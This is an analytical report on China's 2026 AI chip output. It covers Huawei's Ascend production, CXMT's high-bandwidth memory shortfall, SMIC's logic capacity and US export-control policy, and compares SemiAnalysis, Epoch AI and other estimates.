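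Listing CXMT now would probably have little effect on its output in 2026. Patel and colleagues write that the company expected to be listed in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027. Until then, its output depends more on how fast it can install the machines and how many working stacks they produce. A listing could still hold back later expansion. But Patel and colleagues warn that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity to stack CXMT's memory, so BIS would have to cover them too.

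In July 2026, some American lawmakers urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory chips, according to Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*. They were reacting to interest from Apple and other American companies in buying them. An import ban could reduce CXMT's income, but it would not affect the supply of foreign HBM to China.

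### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November, it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. China also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

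The suspension of the Affiliates Rule helps subsidiaries of listed companies such as Huawei buy goods that other Chinese companies can get without a license. HBM exports to China still need a license, whoever the buyer is. The rule would not have restricted CXMT unless a listed company owned at least half of it.

BIS issued a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This control excludes HBM, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Another part of the rule matters more for Huawei. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the new rule gives designers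 in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This should make it harder to repeat the kind of purchase that supplied Huawei's TSMC dies, so the rule would affect Ascend production mainly through the supply of logic dies, not memory.

### What China's request reveals

In the 2025 trade talks, China asked for looser controls on HBM and, according to Patel and colleagues, on related tools. They call it "telling" that Beijing did not also ask for help with logic, and infer that logic does not limit production.

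The request suggests that China was short of memory, but it is weak evidence that China had plenty of logic dies. Memory is the tighter limit even under J.P. Morgan's cautious estimate of Chinese die output, so a negotiator would ask for memory first whether they believed that estimate or thought SMIC could supply five million chips.

China also had reasons unrelated to supply for leaving logic chips out of its request. Washington could relax its own HBM rule, but sales of the most important lithography machines also need Dutch approval. Asking for access to TSMC would have meant asking the United States to reverse long-standing restrictions on Huawei. Beijing may also have preferred to protect SMIC's market while buying HBM, the component Chinese companies were furthest from replacing.

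### The dispute over tighter controls

Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula argued for tighter export controls in AI Frontiers in February 2026. They say BIS should base its limits on what China can mass-produce, because anything better that China can import relieves a shortage. They want BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List and to persuade Japan to restrict its suppliers, threatening to withdraw Japan's exemption only as a last resort. They would also press the Netherlands to stop the servicing of lithography machines in China. They want BIS to announce new controls with as little warning as possible to prevent another rush of purchases. They also support rewards for whistleblowers and a 60% increase in BIS's budget, to $303 million.

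One argument against this is that China can retaliate. According to Patel and colleagues, Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia chip sales to get China to restart shipments of critical materials. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule as part of the same truce, which listing CXMT could upset. Acting without warning would also leave less time to win over Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the relevant tools. Grunewald and Akula accept this trade-off but would put speed first.

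The Trump administration allowed H200 sales in the hope that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want Huawei's. Grunewald and Akula reply that this works only if Huawei cannot get the memory to make competitive chips, so they see HBM controls as a necessary part of the strategy. A longer-term objection to controls is that they encourage China to replace foreign suppliers. BIS wrote in 2024 that China had responded to earlier equipment controls by funding its own toolmakers. SemiAnalysis considers it "inevitable" that CXMT will convert DRAM lines to HBM, which would mean that tighter controls can only delay Chinese HBM.

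The value of a delay depends on SMIC's capacity. Huawei would lose far more chips in a year without enough memory if SemiAnalysis is right about that capacity than if J.P. Morgan is, but the risk of Chinese retaliation would be the same.

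## Did Chinese output fall in 2026 as forecast?

Total output probably rose. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, after 805,000 Ascends of all types in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But it expects only 240,000 of them to contain Chinese HBM, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure. The others use different memory:

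| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Source of memory | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese DRAM that is not HBM | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | Leftover Korean stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 4 TB/s |

The chips with HBM add up to 750,000, slightly fewer than the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The 950PR accounts for all of the growth.

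SemiAnalysis predicted a fall assuming no smuggling. Epoch AI attributes 230,000 of the 2026 chips to smuggled memory. These are the 80,000 950DTs and 150,000 910Cs that depend on memory smuggled in 2025. Without them, the total is 1.27 million, still far more than in 2025. Without the 950PRs as well, it is 520,000, about a third less than SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure. On these estimates, the forecast failed mainly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM, and partly because the stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

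The 1.5 million figure is a modeled estimate that relies partly on Huawei's own targets. Half of it comes from a plan to ship about 750,000 950PRs, which two insiders described to Reuters in March, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). The insiders expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million Ascend shipments, but that figure was also Huawei's expectation. In September, Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

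Huawei's revenue forecast is roughly consistent with an output of more than a million AI chips in 2026. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it had received by the spring, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). The 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion at the prices Huawei was charging early in the year. However, Huawei may not deliver everything that customers ordered.

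### What the 950PR gives up

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as its own type of HBM, but hasn't said who makes it or how. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. When production began, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM.

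The insiders quoted by RTHK partly support this inference. They said the basic 950PR uses "traditional DDR memory" and costs about 50,000 yuan, while a premium version with HBM costs about 70,000. The premium version is unlikely to be the 950DT, which cost far more by the summer. If it is a second kind of 950PR, some of the 750,000 chips do need HBM.

The loss of bandwidth matters most when a model is generating its answer. Suppose a chip holds 80 gigabytes of a model's weights and must read them all for each new token. A 950PR could read them 20 times a second, a 910C 40 times and a 950DT 50 times, so the 950PR could produce at most 20 tokens a second for one user. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it must still read a separate record of each conversation.

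Slower memory hardly slows prefill, the first stage of answering, because the chip can process thousands of prompt tokens each time it reads the weights. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, so it should handle prefill about as well.

SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory for leading models and large-scale use, but Huawei's customers found a use for it, and SemiAnalysis underestimated how many chips Huawei could sell. RTHK reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, and Reuters reported that it accounted for most of Huawei's AI chip orders by May. SemiAnalysis was right that slower memory has limits, though. Every answer also needs the second stage, in which the model writes the text, so a company that buys 950PRs needs other chips with faster memory for that stage. Reinforcement learning also needs faster memory, because the model writes large numbers of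 trial answers during training.

The count of 1.5 million also overstates the growth in computing power. Epoch AI converts it to 880,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could theoretically do the same amount of arithmetic. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, which implies that each 910C counts as about 0.8 of one. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 come to about 580,000 H100-equivalents. Computing power would then have grown by about 50% in 2026, while the number of chips grew by 86%. The conversion leaves out the 950's faster, less precise mode, so it may understate the new chips' computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

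### How much HBM can China make?

SemiAnalysis forecast about two million stacks from CXMT. Grunewald and Akula's forecast, published in AI Frontiers in February 2026, was higher. They guessed that Chinese companies would make about seven million "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 chips. Their arithmetic works only if they meant stacks: seven million stacks, at eight per chip and a 70% packaging yield, would be enough for 612,500 chips. Seven million actual dies, in stacks of eight, would be enough for only 77,000. They call their estimates "highly uncertain".

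Epoch AI's estimate implies fewer stacks than either forecast. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DTs for 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory in four stacks, so 240,000 of them contain 960,000 stacks. At the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI uses for older Ascends, Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks to make them. Epoch AI's number of chips is close to SemiAnalysis's partly by coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has less memory but that each chip needs half as many stacks.

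This table converts each estimate into chips under the same assumptions:

| Estimate for 2026 | Stacks | Chips with eight stacks, no losses | Chips with eight stacks, 70% yield | Chips with four stacks, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis (CXMT) | 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 | 350,000 |
| AI Frontiers (all China) | 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 | 1,225,000 |
| Epoch AI (Huawei's supply only) | 1.2 million | 150,000 | 105,000 | 210,000 |

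Timing has an even larger effect. Epoch AI relies on a June SemiAnalysis article, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which estimated that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. If CXMT had used 30,000 wafers a month all year with no delay, Epoch AI's method would give nearly a million 950DTs. The two adjustments together cut the estimate to a quarter of that.

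CXMT also gets few good stacks from each wafer. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of its HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Ordinary DRAM gives the company more than three times as many bits per wafer and earns higher margins. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on sales of ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. The worldwide memory shortage therefore gives CXMT a reason to delay the HBM that Huawei needs. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to make more HBM, because they think the Chinese government will press it to do so.

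Other reports suggest that even the lower estimates for 2026 may be too high. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical problems and requirements to use local suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. JHICC, a smaller Chinese DRAM maker, was producing HBM2E on a small scale, mainly for testing and niche uses. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.2 million Chinese stacks that Epoch AI's estimate requires. Huawei had also scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, which left little time to make 240,000 of them.

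Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would have needed 4.8 million HBM stacks, more than twice what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make. Huawei must have expected a large reserve of foreign HBM, new smuggled supplies or much faster progress at CXMT.

### The evidence from autumn 2026

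In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Its rivals Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised prices. Reuters' unnamed sources blamed the increases on the cost of HBM.

The prices of Huawei's other chips suggest that HBM was only part of the reason. The price of the 910C, which uses HBM, had risen 22% since the start of the year, from about 90,000 to 110,000 yuan. The price of the 950PR had risen by a third, from about 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has no HBM, its price must have risen because of strong demand or the higher cost of other parts, including ordinary DRAM.

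Buyers everywhere were short of HBM, so higher memory prices don't by themselves show that export controls were limiting Huawei. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence. Reuters' sources said that grey-market HBM in China typically cost several times what foreign buyers paid. According to Stan, a Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, four stacks for a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Some of the premium covers the smugglers' risk and the many stacks they damage while removing them from decoy processors. But Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay it if they could get enough memory another way.

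CXMT was still far from replacing these imports. Reuters reported on 28 October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it could get about three times as many usable stacks from the same wafers. One source expected limited production to begin within two months and said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, which may only just come true, but the memory will come too late for that year's Ascend chips.

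Reuters' sources also said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase output. This is the most direct support for SemiAnalysis's view that memory is the bottleneck, though the sources were anonymous and described the industry as a whole.

A week later, The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei had told customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The request would make sense if Huawei has, or expects to have, logic dies waiting for memory. But it would also let Huawei pass the cost and legal risk of buying smuggled parts to its customers. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), so the request is evidence more about 2027 than 2026.

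### Could SMIC still be the limit?

Epoch AI assumes in its model that HBM is the binding constraint. It acknowledges that if logic dies or packaging ran short first, its figures for output from Chinese HBM would be upper limits. The results therefore can't show that SMIC has spare capacity.

Some analysts think factories also limit Chinese AI chip output. 3DTested calls both HBM and factory capacity "towering bottlenecks". J.P. Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with at most 850,000 large dies in 2026. An older analysis by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that Huawei had switched on fewer processing cores in the 910B than in its predecessor. CSET thought the likely reason was poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

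Huawei's reported plan for dies also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would increase Ascend output to up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate requires three million dies, plus enough to cover any packaging losses. Either Huawei has obtained many more dies than it planned, or it will fall well short of 1.5 million chips.

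Smaller dies could explain some of the increase. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to improve yield. A wafer that holds 80 of the old dies would hold about 133 of the new ones. If 20% of the old dies work, about 38% of the new ones would work at the same defect rate. SMIC would then get about 50 working dies per wafer instead of 16.

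At those yields and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need about 10,000 wafers a month to make Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, or slightly fewer if it still had TSMC dies. That is about half of the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC was processing by the lower estimates, and less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000. SMIC could supply the dies even in the worse case, but only by taking a lot of capacity from phones and from other customers. Huawei's decision to shrink its dies suggests that logic supply mattered to it, even if memory was scarcer.

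Other analysts expect the memory shortage to ease quickly. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, expects China's total DRAM capacity to reach about 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026*. Several companies besides CXMT are building or equipping plants. CXMT can also pay for expansion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier, according to Chen (2026), *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*.

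These figures cover all DRAM, and Chen reports that CXMT still trails in yields, equipment and HBM. More wafers would help Huawei only if memory makers turned them into working HBM stacks. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China processes two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

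### How the constraint could shift by 2028

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these differences mean Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone.

Epoch AI expects the first ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, as CXMT raises its yields and increases HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month. But it expects the second to rise to nine, because Nvidia's chips will improve faster than Huawei's. The overall gap would still be about 100 to one, but weaker chips would account for much more of it. The second ratio depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and more memory would lower the ratio.

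This forecast concerns Huawei's position relative to Nvidia. Epoch AI still assumes that HBM will determine how many Ascend chips Huawei can make through 2028. Huawei could get more computing power from the same memory by putting more logic in each chip, but would then need more wafers from SMIC, whose capacity could become the limit.
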